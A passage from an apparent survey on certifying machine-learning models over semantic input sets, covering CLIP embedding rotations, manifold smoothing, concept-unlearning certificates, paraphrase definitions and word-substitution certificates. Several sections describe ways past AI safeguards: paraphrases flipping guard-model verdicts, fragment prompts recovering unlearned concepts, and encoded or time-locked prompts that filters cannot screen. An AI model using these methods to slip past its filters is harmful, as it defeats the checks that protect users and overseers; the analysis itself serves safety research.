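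That tolerance is small. If the two class prompts have a similarity of 0.9, they are 0.447 apart, and a tolerance of 0.03 corresponds to δ = 0.067. This covers only images whose embeddings have a similarity of at least 0.998 with the rotated one. For the gyoza photograph, the nearest real photographs at the "triangular" end had a similarity of about 0.92, a distance of 0.4. With δ = 0.4, the tolerance would be 0.18, which is larger than the margin at any point in the example, so nothing would be certified. This comparison overstates the problem, because those photographs differ from the original in more than shape. But Yang and colleagues tried a range of values for δ without estimating the true one.

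Their formal definition of δ is harder still to satisfy, because it limits the distance between any image and a text that matches it. In CLIP, the two are far apart. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) describes image and text embeddings as occupying regions that do not overlap. Classification still works despite this modality gap because, as Grassucci, Cicchetti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics*, the right caption only has to be more similar to the image than the others are. The tolerance δ, however, depends on the distance itself. Since no margin can exceed ‖u₁ − u₂‖, a δ of 1 or more rules out every certificate, and δ is at least 1 if any matching pair has a similarity of 0.5 or less. Matching pairs in CLIP commonly have similarities around 0.3.

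A larger δ also adds embeddings that may not correspond to any sensible image. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports this problem in an earlier system that used CLIP to check specifications that name concepts in ordinary words. The properties held only in small regions, and violations often came from noise in the input region.

### Comparison with sequences of images

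To test whether the rotation follows a real change, Yang and colleagues collected sequences of images in which one attribute changes gradually. They fitted an arc to the embeddings of each sequence and measured the share of the arc on which the prediction stays the same. The discrepancy is the difference between this share and the share for the rotation. If the prediction stays the same over 80% of the arc and 70% of the rotation, the discrepancy is 10 percentage points.

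They used ExactLine, applied to blends of the first and last image, as the baseline. These are some of the mean discrepancies:

| Sequences | ExactLine | Rotation, end point from text | Rotation, end point from image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated images, average of ten comparisons | 12.6% | 7.0% | 4.5% |
| Real cars, colour | 32.8% | 11.3% | 6.2% |
| Real flowers, shape | 23.5% | 10.3% | 8.7% |
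| Real aircraft, viewpoint | 31.9% | 26.8% | 27.4% |
| Real aircraft, background | 13.0% | 14.9% | 11.0% |

The text version did better than the blends in nine of the ten comparisons on generated images, although it did not use the last image. It usually did better on real photographs too, with aircraft backgrounds among the exceptions. But a blend is a weak baseline because it overlays two photographs, like a double exposure. ExactLine is exact only for piecewise-linear networks, and the CLIP model in these tests is a transformer, so the table compares two choices of path and gives little evidence about the strength of the proofs.

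The text version has a discrepancy of exactly zero in at least eight of the 24 comparisons on real photographs. Yang and colleagues note that this can happen when the prediction never changes along the sequence, in which case the test shows little about whether the method finds the right turning point.

The real sequences are also a partly circular reference, because their order comes largely from the same CLIP similarity score that defines the rotation. The researchers grouped photographs of each class, ranked the groups by their CLIP similarity to the prompt, and picked representative images by hand. The generated sequences avoid this circularity, but they cover only three classes per dataset.

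### Whether the image becomes more triangular

Yang and colleagues assume that the similarity between an image's embedding and the prompt's embedding measures how triangular the image is. Under this assumption, rotating the image's embedding toward "triangular" makes the image more triangular by definition. Experiments would be needed to find out whether a person would agree.

As evidence, they took pairs of classes, such as dotted and knitted textures, and computed the direction from the average image embedding of one class to that of the other. Images further along this direction more often belonged to the second class. This shows that the embeddings separate dotted surfaces from knitted ones, but not that they order surfaces by how dotted they are. The direction was also computed from images, whereas the certificate takes its direction from text.

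Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *On the rankability of visual embeddings*, fitted one direction per attribute to labelled images and tested whether it sorted new images correctly. A score of 1 means perfect order and a score of about 0 means none. One version of CLIP scored 0.92 for people's ages and 0.92 for how far a head nods up or down, but only 0.36 for how far a head turns sideways and 0.02 for how far it tilts. Encoders retrained for the task averaged 0.97 and 0.86 on the last two, so the photographs do show these angles. Rotating an embedding may therefore work for "older" but mean very little for "tilted". The large discrepancy for aircraft viewpoints fits this pattern. Sonthalia and colleagues did not test shape.

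The prompts add further uncertainty. *Cross the Gap* (2025) points out that CLIP's training never compares one text with another. The angle between two captions can therefore vary widely even when both are equally similar to an image, and this angle determines where the text version of the range ends. The title of *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) names another problem. A bag-of-words model records which words occur but not which word describes which. If CLIP matches images to text this way, an image of round gyoza on a triangular plate could score well with "triangular gyoza".

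The rotation may also change the embedding very little. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.3 with each prompt, and the prompts have a similarity of 0.9 with each other. The part of the image's embedding inside the plane then has a length of only 0.31, and rotating that part all the way to the second prompt leaves the whole embedding with a similarity of 0.998 to the original. Folding an actual gyoza into a triangle would probably move the embedding further.

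### The image encoder stays outside the proof

The image encoder runs once, on the original photograph, and the certificate is computed from its output. This calculation does not show that any image has the embedding z(φ), or that the encoder would map an image of a triangular gyoza close to it. The certificate also does not cover an attacker who shifts the embedding by adding faint noise to the pixels.

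The certificate gives the right answer for a new photograph whose embedding lies within δ of the certified curve, but anyone who has computed that embedding can classify the photograph directly with a few inner products. The certificate would be valuable for photographs that nobody has taken yet, but there is no evidence that their embeddings will lie near the curve. Yang and colleagues warn against reading their results as guarantees for safety-critical deployment. They suggest using the intervals to compare models and prompts, which is a much less demanding use.

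### Smoothing along the variation between neighbours

*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, 2026) takes its directions from data instead of words. The method finds the 500 images in a dataset closest to the photograph x and computes their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much they vary in each direction. It then adds noise with covariance σ²Σ, whereas ordinary randomized smoothing adds equal noise in every direction. If the 500 images differ mostly around the mouth, most of the noise falls there too.

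The usual radius formula requires equal noise in all directions. Whitening makes the noise equal by dividing the coordinate in each direction by the neighbours' standard deviation along it. The certified region is a ball of radius r = σΦ⁻¹(p) in the whitened coordinates. Undoing the division turns the ball into an ellipsoid whose half-width in each direction is r times the neighbours' standard deviation. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, r is 1.16, so the region extends 5.8 either way in a direction where the standard deviation is 5, and 0.12 where it is 0.1.

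Niazi and colleagues tested this on a classifier that detects smiles in CelebA photographs. With σ = 0.5, certified accuracy on 100 test images was 92% for their method, the same as the classifier's accuracy without noise, and 45% for ordinary smoothing. The latter is low because, with that much pixel noise, the classifier predicts "no smile" for every image, which is correct only for the 45 people who are not smiling.

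### Equal settings, unequal noise

The two methods define σ differently. In ordinary smoothing it is the standard deviation of the noise on each of 150,528 pixel values, whereas in manifold smoothing it multiplies the variation among neighbours, which is small in most directions. At σ = 0.5, the typical Euclidean length of the noise is 194 for ordinary smoothing and 30 for manifold smoothing, so the headline figures compare the methods at very different noise levels.

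Niazi and colleagues acknowledge this and report two further baselines with noise of the same length as their own:

| Type of noise | Certified accuracy, σ = 0.5 | Certified accuracy, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All directions, ordinary length | 45% | 45% |
| All directions, matched length | 80% | 47% |
| Neighbours' directions only, equal variance, matched length | 89% | 82% |
| Manifold smoothing | 91% | 86% |

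At σ = 0.5, making the noise shorter accounts for 35 of the 46 percentage points between the first and last rows. At σ = 1, it accounts for only 2 of 41, while restricting the noise to the neighbours' directions accounts for 35. The method therefore has a real advantage under strong noise, but the gap between 92% and 45% is mostly due to the difference in the amount of noise. Scaling each direction by its local variance adds two to four images out of 100.

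Certified accuracy also counts any correct answer with a radius above zero, so it doesn't compare the certified regions. One region is a ball that extends in all directions, while the other is an ellipsoid that extends in at most 499 directions and has no thickness in the rest.

Niazi and colleagues added noise to CLIP's image embeddings and tested how often CLIP picked the right caption over others in which a noun had been replaced by a security-related word. At σ = 0.1, its success rate was 94% lower with ordinary noise and 17% lower with manifold noise than on the original captions. The experiment measures how well CLIP works under each kind of noise, so it doesn't certify a set of images either.

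### Whether variation between neighbours is meaning

The neighbours of a face include people with different mouths, hair and skin. The classifier's task is to detect smiles, yet Niazi and colleagues list "altered smiles" among the changes their noise produces and present this as evidence that the noise is meaningful. If the noise turns a smile into a neutral expression, the correct answer changes, but the certificate requires the prediction to stay the same. A semantic input set for this task would have to exclude such changes, but the method selects neighbours without considering their labels. No human raters checked whether the altered faces kept their original expression.

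The neighbours are also close in pixel distance, the measure that semantic input sets were meant to replace. Pixel distance works tolerably for CelebA because the faces are centred and similar in size, but Niazi and colleagues acknowledge that it suits ordinary photographs less well. Even with centred faces, a weighted sum of several people's pixels may look like a double exposure.

Coverage is also low. Whitening the 499 directions that 500 neighbouring images can span places every two of those images √998, or about 31.6, apart. The average certified radius at σ = 0.5 was only 0.68, so a region of that size can contain at most one of the 500 real faces that defined it. The region extends only along those 499 directions, so a new photograph of the same person will almost never lie inside it.

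The guarantee is also limited because the noise depends on the input. In ordinary smoothing, one classifier handles every image, so a certificate for x establishes how the system would classify an altered image z. Here, a system that received z would look up the neighbours of z, add different noise and might return a different answer. Niazi and colleagues prove that the prediction for z matches the one for x if the noise still comes from the neighbours of x, but a deployer who receives only z cannot apply this theorem.

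### Certifying that an image generator has lost a concept

Directions in embedding space can also define sets of text inputs. Concept unlearning edits a text-to-image model so that it stops producing a concept, such as a painter's style or a celebrity's face. Developers usually test the edit with attacks, which search for prompts that still produce the concept. *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Mansi, Marzari and Leofante, 2026) shows that the result depends on the number of queries. For one edited model, the attacks' success rate rose from 0% with 100 queries to 65% with 10,000.

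They propose a statistical certificate over a set of text embeddings. A simple classifier, trained to tell prompts that mention the concept from neutral ones, supplies a direction. The set contains every embedding that one can reach from any of 600 prompts by moving a limited distance along this direction. One classifier then checks whether a moved embedding still expresses the concept, and another checks whether the generated image shows it. With high confidence, the probability of producing the concept is at most

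p₁ + p₂ + e₁ + e₂ + ε.

Here p₁ is the share of moved embeddings that no longer seem to express the concept, which the method conservatively counts as failures. p₂ is the share of generated images that show the concept, e₁ and e₂ are the two classifiers' error rates, and ε allows for sampling error. For violent images from SDXL-Turbo before any unlearning, Mansi and colleagues calculate a bound of 0.268 + 0.158 + 0.134 + 0.137 + 0.040 = 0.737, at 99% confidence. Only 0.158 of this comes from images classified as violent. If an edit removed all of those images and changed nothing else, the bound would still be 0.579.

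The lowest bounds in the study are for one unlearning method on the model SD-Turbo, where they average 5.1% for artistic styles and 5.3% for celebrities. The allowance for sampling error is 4 percentage points, which leaves little more than 1 for everything else, including the errors of both classifiers. This is hard to reconcile with the accuracies of 94% and 93% that Mansi and colleagues list for those classifiers.

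The stated sampling error is also too small for a claim about prompts in general. Each certificate uses about 138,000 embeddings, but these are about 230 variations of each of only 600 prompts. The calculation is valid for those 600 prompts, but for new prompts on the same concept the effective sample is closer to 600, and the allowance for p₁ alone would grow from 0.5 to about 7.6 percentage points. The variations also cluster around the point where the classifier stops detecting the concept, so the average describes borderline requests, and a plain request may succeed more often.

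Mansi and colleagues compared the certificate with up to three attacks in 36 combinations of model, unlearning method and type of concept. The bound was higher than every attack's success rate in 32 combinations, and at least one attack's success rate exceeded it in the other four. These results neither confirm nor refute the bound, because the attacks draw on different prompts from the certificate. But the four exceptions show that the certificate's set omits inputs that matter. Many of the successful prompts were strings of word fragments with no clear meaning, which Mansi and colleagues consider unrealistic. Ordinary users may not write such prompts, but someone trying to recover a removed concept has no reason to write prompts that make sense.

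## Whether "all paraphrases of a request" is a definite set

A medical chatbot should give the same advice however a patient words the question. To verify that it does, someone has to decide which wordings belong to the input set. A formula defines the input set for rotation and fog, but there is no such formula for paraphrases.

A common substitute for the set of all paraphrases is the set of texts close to the original. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, argue that defining robustness by closeness suits images better than language. The set can omit paraphrases. A model that is robust around the review "the movie was good" also handles "the film was nice", but it may not handle "an enjoyable thriller", which expresses much the same opinion in different words. The set can also include texts with the opposite meaning, since many embeddings place "good" and "bad" close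 together.

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska define robustness in terms of rules of language. A rule turns a text into a set of variants, and an oracle, an idealized judge that is never wrong, must accept all of them as suitable for the task. A model is robust to the rule if its average performance on the variants is at most slightly below its usual performance. The variants need not be paraphrases. In the main example, the rule turns "the movie was good" into "a bad film", and the model has to change its answer. The larger difficulty is that no such oracle exists. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska suggest using humans in its place, so membership in the set again depends on human judgment.

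### Four definitions and two test questions

*Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) defines paraphrases as units of language that have the same meaning but may differ in words and structure. Researchers define "the same meaning" precisely in several ways. These definitions give different results even for simple pairs, such as "Are you a robot?" and "Am I speaking with a person?", or "Can I take ibuprofen after a glass of wine?" and the same question with "bottle" instead of "glass".

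**Mutual entailment.** *Propaganda AI* (2025) treats two answers as equivalent if each entails the other, so that neither can be true without the other. Questions are neither true nor false, but two questions can be called equivalent if a full answer to either also answers the other. The robot and person questions then match only if whoever replies must be either a robot or a person. The glass and bottle questions do not match. *BALAR* (2026) also accepts entailment in only one direction, so that a correct answer may omit minor details. Under that rule, "yes, after any amount of wine" matches "yes, after a glass", although the first is much more dangerous advice.

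**Same intent.** *The R-U-A-Robot Dataset* (Gros, Li and Yu, 2021) contains over 2,500 phrasings related to the intent of "Are you a robot?" and over 2,500 near misses, for which merely confirming that the system is not human would be an inadequate or awkward reply. Both robot questions plausibly share an intent. Whether the wine questions do depends on how specifically the intent is described. "Find out whether ibuprofen is safe with alcohol" covers both, while "find out whether it is safe after what I drank tonight" separates them.

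**Same correct answer.** An honest chatbot answers "yes" to the first robot question and "no" to the second, so it would fail a specification that requires identical answers. The output condition should instead require the reply to disclose that the chatbot is a machine. This definition also counts too many requests as paraphrases, since replacing the wine with beer probably leaves the advice unchanged but asks something else. A paraphrase can even solve part of the problem, as in *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026), where a paraphrase of a maths problem replaced "five pen pals and stopped writing to two" with "the remaining 3".

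Two sentences can count as paraphrases if a judge accepts them as equivalent. For *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), native speakers accepted a pair if both sentences made the same factual claim. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) gives a language model stricter instructions. The model must reject any change to a number, entity or condition, and the main entities must appear explicitly, though similar words are acceptable. A judge that follows these instructions rejects the bottle example, but it may also reject the person question because that question no longer mentions the robot.

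A judge defines a set only once the judge is fixed, including the wording of its instructions. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) had five language models grade texts under five wordings of the same instructions. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Repeated runs with unchanged instructions scored 0.89, but agreement across wordings averaged 0.40. For judges that compare the content of two texts, the task closest to recognizing paraphrases, agreement across wordings was 0.39. Human annotators given the reworded instructions reached 0.80.

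### Chains of acceptable rewrites

A numerical similarity score doesn't settle these disputes, because someone still has to choose the cut-off. *Evaluating NL2SQL via SQL2NL* (2025) reports that paraphrased database questions with scores above 0.6 preserve the original meaning, while Subasic and colleagues cite 0.80 as a common threshold for high similarity. Their reworded instructions averaged 0.93, and higher similarity between two wordings did not predict closer agreement between the resulting verdicts.

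No useful cut-off gives an equivalence relation, because small differences add up. A cosine similarity of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of 37° between two embeddings. Two such steps in the same direction make 74°, which is a similarity of 0.28. Even with a cut-off of 0.95, five steps can bring the similarity down to about zero. The same can happen with a lenient human judge:

1. Can I take ibuprofen after a glass of wine?
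2. Is it OK to take ibuprofen after a drink?
3. Is it OK to take painkillers after drinking?
4. Are painkillers safe for people who have been drinking?
5. Are painkillers safe for drinkers?

Each question is a passable paraphrase of the one before. But the last one is about people who drink regularly and includes opioids, so its right answer may be wrong for the first.

One remedy is to compare every candidate with the original question only. This gives a definite set for a given score and cut-off, but the set depends on which wording is treated as the original. The third question may be in the sets around both the first and the fifth, even though the first and fifth are not in each other's sets. Including every question that a chain can reach removes this dependence, but the set may then grow to include almost any question.

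In principle, strict mutual entailment avoids the problem, though a model that judges entailment can still make inconsistent mistakes. The looser rule in *BALAR* does not. Under that rule, "He slipped on ice and fell" matches "he fell", which matches "he fell because a dog pushed him", but the first and last sentences give different causes for the fall.

Experiments with repeated rewriting show that drift is possible but not inevitable. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) had models repeatedly rephrase 30 news documents, with instructions to preserve the full meaning. Similarity to the original fell quickly, and most steeply when three different models took turns. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025), similarity dropped at the first step and then declined only slightly for most models. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) found that some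 chains of rewrites keep drifting while others settle into short cycles. None of these experiments selected rewrites to increase drift, so they do not show how far a deliberately chosen sequence of acceptable rewrites could drift from the original.

### Context, indirect requests and translation

"Can I take it with wine?" is a paraphrase of the ibuprofen question only if the conversation has already mentioned ibuprofen, so either the set has to contain whole conversations or the specification has to fix the context. The specification also has to state whether added material counts as part of the request. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tests safety classifiers by presenting the same harmful query alone and among retrieved documents, and counting how often the verdict changes. The documents change the meaning of the complete input but not of the query, so the two inputs are paraphrases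 only if the documents don't count as part of the request.

Indirect requests depend even more on context. "I've had some wine and my head is killing me" may be a question about painkillers when said to a pharmacist and a complaint when said to a friend. It has no literal answer to compare, so it would count as a paraphrase only under the definition by intent, or if a judge looks for intent.

It is unclear whether a translation counts as a paraphrase. A translation normally preserves the request, and a safety requirement that left out other languages would have an obvious gap. But French, for example, has a familiar and a formal word for "you", so a translator has to add information that the English lacks. The native speakers in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* compared only sentences in the same language and script, so their judgments don't settle the question.

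Whether an encoded request belongs to the set of paraphrases depends on the reader. A question in Morse code means the same as the original only to someone who knows Morse.

### How studies sample the set

In practice, researchers test a handful of paraphrases per question. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, prompted GPT-4.1 Mini to rewrite questions with cues such as "formal", "casual" or "reorder the clauses". They discarded rewrites that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. They then used GPT-4.1 Mini to check whether each remaining rewrite was a request for the same thing, and a separate model to check entailment in both directions. Human annotators agreed with the result on 92% to 98% of about 1,250 pairs, depending on the dataset.

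They tested 13 models on factual questions and maths problems. Average accuracy changed by at most 7.3 percentage points under paraphrase, but results on individual questions changed more. One small model, Qwen-3 1.7B, had the same accuracy on the original questions of one dataset as it did by majority vote over the paraphrases, yet the two results differed for 23% of the questions. This figure includes switches between a wrong answer and no answer.

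Faulty paraphrases may explain part of the instability. On GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, humans disagreed with the filters on 7.6% of pairs. If all the disputed pairs were faulty paraphrases, spread evenly over sets of about eight, half the sets would contain at least one, whereas GPT-4.1 gave both right and wrong answers in only 15% of the sets.

Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K test using only paraphrases that GPT-5 also accepted. They conclude that stricter filtering leaves the results intact. This holds for weaker models such as GPT-3.5, whose original and majority results still differed on about 13% of problems. But the rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1 Mini, so between a third and a half of their measured instability disappeared.

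Strict filters reduce coverage. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) compared GPT-4o Mini's verdicts on paraphrases with those of GPT-5 Mini. GPT-5 Mini rejected only 1% to 2% of the paraphrases that GPT-4o Mini had accepted. But measured against GPT-5 Mini, GPT-4o Mini had a false negative rate of 8% to 52%, so it discarded many paraphrases that GPT-5 Mini would have kept.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, distinguish an inquiry, the underlying question, from its formulations. They define accessibility as the probability that a model succeeds on a formulation drawn from a distribution D. Since D is generally unknown, they approximate it with a set of equally weighted generated formulations, typically seven to ten per inquiry. They call an inquiry "reliable" if the model succeeds on all of them, and note that this label covers only the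 wordings they tested.

A perfect score on so few wordings is weak evidence about the rest. If a model answers seven randomly drawn formulations correctly, its failure rate on others could still be as high as 35%, at 95% confidence. These formulations were also not drawn at random from what users write, since one model wrote them and the filters removed doubtful cases. The prompts in the earlier study specified natural, fluent sentences, while users misspell words and leave sentences unfinished.

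The later study does show that wording affects answers beyond the randomness of sampling. In 11 of 12 comparisons, answers to different wordings disagreed more often than repeated answers to the same wording. For Qwen-3 8B on one set of factual questions, the disagreement rates were 17.2% across wordings and 6.6% across repeats.

### Safety classifiers under paraphrase

Guard models are classifiers that check whether a chatbot's responses are safe. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, paraphrased responses and scored each version with six guard models. The score is the estimated probability that the response is safe, and a score below 0.5 means "unsafe". The table gives the share of responses for which at least one paraphrase received the opposite verdict.

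| Guard model | Original score up to 0.25 (unsafe) | Between 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.75 or higher (safe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard v3 8B | 50% | 83% | 0.25% |
| LLaMA Guard v3 1B | 75% | 77% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian v3.1 8B | 60% | 24% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian v3.1 2B | 36% | 49% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 39% | 50% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53% | 51% | 0.49% |

The first column is the most worrying because rewriting a response that the guard confidently blocked can make it look safe. Round values such as 50%, 60% and 75% suggest that few responses fell in this range, so the exact rates are uncertain.

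Some of these changes may also be correct. A small model, Qwen 1.5 4B, both wrote the paraphrases and judged them. On sentence pairs with human similarity ratings, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were similar enough. Pinneri and Louizos raised this to 92% by requiring very high confidence, but the judge then accepted only 24 pairs and missed over 93% of the similar ones. Its precision is probably better on rewrites generated as paraphrases, since more of them are real paraphrases.

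In one of Pinneri and Louizos's examples, rewriting "Don't let anyone in" as "Prevent any unauthorized access" raises the safety score from LLaMA Guard 8B from 0.21 to 0.90. The new verdict is reasonable, because the rewrite permits authorized access and reads like ordinary security advice. They then trained the guard to score paraphrases alike. The scores became 0.12 and 0.44, so the guard now classifies the security advice as unsafe.

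This training reduced the average rate of changed verdicts by 45% to 81%, depending on the model, and accuracy on a separate benchmark rose for five of the six. The gains carried over only partly to unfamiliar styles such as legalese and pirate talk. In those styles, the rate of changed verdicts for confidently safe responses rose from 6.5% to 10.0% for LLaMA Guard 8B and from 18.9% to 26.9% for Granite Guardian 8B. A guard can also be consistent but useless, since one that calls everything safe never changes its verdict. Training each set of paraphrases toward its mean score moved the guards closer to calling everything safe and lowered their accuracy.

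### The undecidability argument

Instead of listing paraphrases in advance, a developer could add a filter that recognizes forbidden content in any wording. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, give two arguments that no filter can do this perfectly. The first concerns computer programs:

1. Some texts describe programs.
2. Whether such a text is permissible depends on what the program does, not on how someone wrote it.
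3. Some behaviours are permissible and others are not.
4. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour is of the permissible kind.

No filter can therefore classify every text correctly. The theorem assumes computers with unlimited memory, so, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge, it does not strictly apply to real ones. The theorem also does not rule out a filter that rejects every program it cannot prove harmless. Such a filter is sound but incomplete, like a verifier that sometimes returns "unknown".

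Their other argument works for texts of limited length:

1. If a text is forbidden, so is any reversible encoding of it, provided that the recipient can decode it.
2. The model can apply any encoding that a user describes.
3. The filter sees only the output and does not know what the recipient can decode.

For any permitted text and any forbidden one, some encoding turns the forbidden text into the permitted one. The recipient might know that encoding, so the filter would have to block the permitted text as well, and must therefore allow everything or nothing.

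This conclusion depends on counting a text as forbidden if any possible recipient could decode it into something forbidden. By that standard, every text is a paraphrase of every other. A specification can avoid this by stating what the recipient knows, for example that they know English but no private code. Glukhov and colleagues concede that attackers usually don't know in advance which outputs the filter permits, and that the argument doesn't cover filters that also see the user's input.

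Neither argument rules out verification over a stated set. Glukhov and colleagues themselves propose a short list of approved templates with blanks, which a developer can check one by one, though limiting requests to these templates makes the model considerably less useful. The check doesn't cover what users put in the blanks, which can determine whether an answer is safe, as in "Can I take [medicine] after [amount] of wine?"

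### The intractability argument

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, argue from limits on computing time. Their main theorem has these premises:

1. The filter runs much faster than the model and has no access to its internal workings when it screens prompts.
2. There are many different innocent prompts, and the filter must accept nearly all of them.
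3. Time-lock puzzles exist. These are messages that a sender can lock quickly but that nobody can open without a set amount of computation, even on many machines at once.
4. The model is one constructed for the proof, which opens puzzles concealed in prompts and follows the instructions inside.

For this model, no such filter can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones, because the filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle. Variants of the theorem extend this result to slower filters if the model has a secret key. A related theorem covers filters on the output, but its proof constructs both the model and the standard of harm.

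Because of the fourth premise, the theorem proves only that some models cannot be protected by a fast filter, not that any particular deployed model is one of them. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model is contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often preceded real attacks. That is a good reason not to rely on a filter for an untrusted model, but the theorem does not establish their broader claim that safety cannot come from filters outside the model.

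Verification over a stated set does not meet the first premise. A verifier works before deployment, can read the model's weights, and may use far more computing time than the model. If the set is a list of 10,000 phrasings of the ibuprofen question, the verifier can run the model on all of them and check the answers. This works even for the model in the proof, because the model would open any puzzle in the list during the run. The theorem is more of a warning about sampling from a broad set such as "all ordinary-looking questions", which could contain harmful prompts that look innocent. If those prompts were rare enough, 10,000 samples would almost certainly miss them.

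Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, verify a set that contains a single prompt. Their tool builds a tree of possible continuations up to a fixed length. At each step it keeps only the most probable next tokens (words or word fragments), for example enough to reach 90% probability but at most three. A standard program then computes the exact probability that the tree produces biased text, for example. If each step keeps 90% of the probability, a tree ten tokens deep covers only about 35% of the total probability of the model's outputs. The researchers also found that replacing a word in the prompt with a synonym can change the result considerably, so a result for one wording can't be assumed to hold for another.

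## Sets of texts reached by small edits

An edit set contains every text reachable from a given text by a stated number or kind of changes to its words, tokens or characters. A program can decide exactly whether a text belongs to the set, because membership does not depend on anyone's judgment, as it does for a paraphrase set. How closely the set matches the texts a person has in mind depends on the task.

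### Synonym substitution

Suppose a sentence has eight words and each word has four acceptable substitutes. Counting the original word, each position has five options, so the set contains 5⁸ = 390,625 sentences. A computer could run a small classifier on all of them, but the number grows exponentially with length. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) report in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* that film reviews on IMDB have a median of 10³¹ variants each.

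Interval bounds can cover all the variants of a sentence made by word substitutions at once. A language network represents each word as a vector, and the method records the lowest and highest value of each coordinate among the word and its substitutes. These ranges form a box. For example, if "film" has the vector (0.2, 0.7), "movie" has (0.3, 0.6) and "picture" has (0.5, 0.9), the box runs from 0.2 to 0.5 in the first coordinate and from 0.6 to 0.9 in the second. An eight-word sentence becomes eight boxes, which the verifier handles by ordinary bound propagation. Like boxes around images, these boxes also contain unintended points, such as (0.5, 0.6), which is not the vector of any word.

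The substitutes for a word are its eight nearest neighbours in a vector space that keeps antonyms apart, excluding any that are too distant or make the text much less probable. Jia and colleagues tested networks on deciding whether an IMDB review is positive and, using the SNLI dataset, whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. Their best networks were provably correct on every variant for 74.2% of the reviews and 72.7% of the SNLI examples.

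These networks were trained to minimize the worst-case bound, which lowered accuracy on unchanged reviews from 89% to 81%. A network of the same type with ordinary training had a certified accuracy of 0.1% on reviews. Loose bounds explain only part of this, because a search for substitutions that cause errors reduced its accuracy to 7.9%. The search reduced the specially trained network's accuracy to 75.0%, less than one percentage point above its certified accuracy. Computing certificates for 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the search took over three hours.

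Jia and colleagues also considered giving each word the same vector as all its neighbours, which would make the network robust automatically. But the neighbours' own neighbours would then have to share that vector too, and following these links put 19,122 of the 50,000 words in one group, including both "good" and "bad". They therefore compare every substitute only with the original word. The same rule keeps chains of paraphrases from drifting.

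### Limiting the number of changes

An attacker or a careless typist may change only a few words. In the eight-word sentence, allowing at most three substitutions leaves 4,065 variants instead of 390,625. One box per word cannot express this limit, because it lets every word change at once.

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, enclose the edited sentences in a different shape. They start with the vectors of the original sentence and of every sentence with one substitution. If the limit is three substitutions, they move each one-substitution vector to three times its distance from the original. A sentence with three substitutions is then the average of three of these moved vectors, so it lies inside the shape they span with the original. The verifier runs the first layer on each corner of the shape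 to get that layer's exact ranges, then uses ordinary intervals for the later layers.

The experiments covered sentiment classification on short film reviews (SST) and topic classification on news items (AG News). The changes either replaced words with synonyms from a database or imitated typing errors by replacing characters with ones from neighbouring keys. The table gives accuracy on unchanged texts, followed by the share of texts that the network classified correctly in every variant.

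| Allowed changes | Ordinary training | Training for verification |
|---|---|---|
| SST, up to 3 synonyms | 84.8%, 69.8% | 81.7%, 76.5% |
| SST, up to 3 typing errors | 79.8%, 10.3% | 74.2%, 73.1% |
| AG News, up to 2 typing errors | 89.5%, 65.1% | 87.6%, 87.1% |

The second figure in each pair is exact because it comes from running the network on every variant, up to 1,436,026 for one sentence, rather than from bounds. Testing by attack can miss variants that the network gets wrong. A network trained against a standard attack had an accuracy of 74.9% on typing errors found by that attack, but only 25.8% when Huang and colleagues tried every variant.

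Both 2019 studies used small networks, and interval bounds become looser as networks get deeper. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) found interval bounds too loose to certify anything for BERT, a widely used transformer. The paper's method certified 76.45% of IMDB reviews against word substitution.

### Why hiding words gives a guarantee

Randomized smoothing avoids the problem of depth, but Gaussian noise has no obvious meaning for words. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, hide parts of the input instead. Their classifier sees only k randomly chosen pixels out of d, and the final answer is the majority vote over many such selections. If an attacker changes r pixels, any selection that misses all r looks exactly as it did before the attack, so its vote stays the same.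 The share of selections that include at least one changed pixel is

Δ = 1 − C(d − r, k) / C(d, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. In the worst case, all these votes go from the right class to a wrong one. If the right class had a share p of the votes, it keeps a majority as long as p − Δ > ½. As with Gaussian noise, p is an estimate, so the guarantee holds at a stated confidence. On MNIST digits, showing 45 of 784 pixels certified at least half of the images against any change to eight pixels.

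The same calculation works for words. Suppose a news item has 40 words and the classifier is given four of them at a time. If an attacker replaces five words, 57% of the four-word selections contain none of the five, so Δ is 0.43 and p must exceed 0.93. With seven replaced words, Δ is above one half and no certificate is possible. The calculation doesn't use a list of synonyms, so the replacements can be any words.

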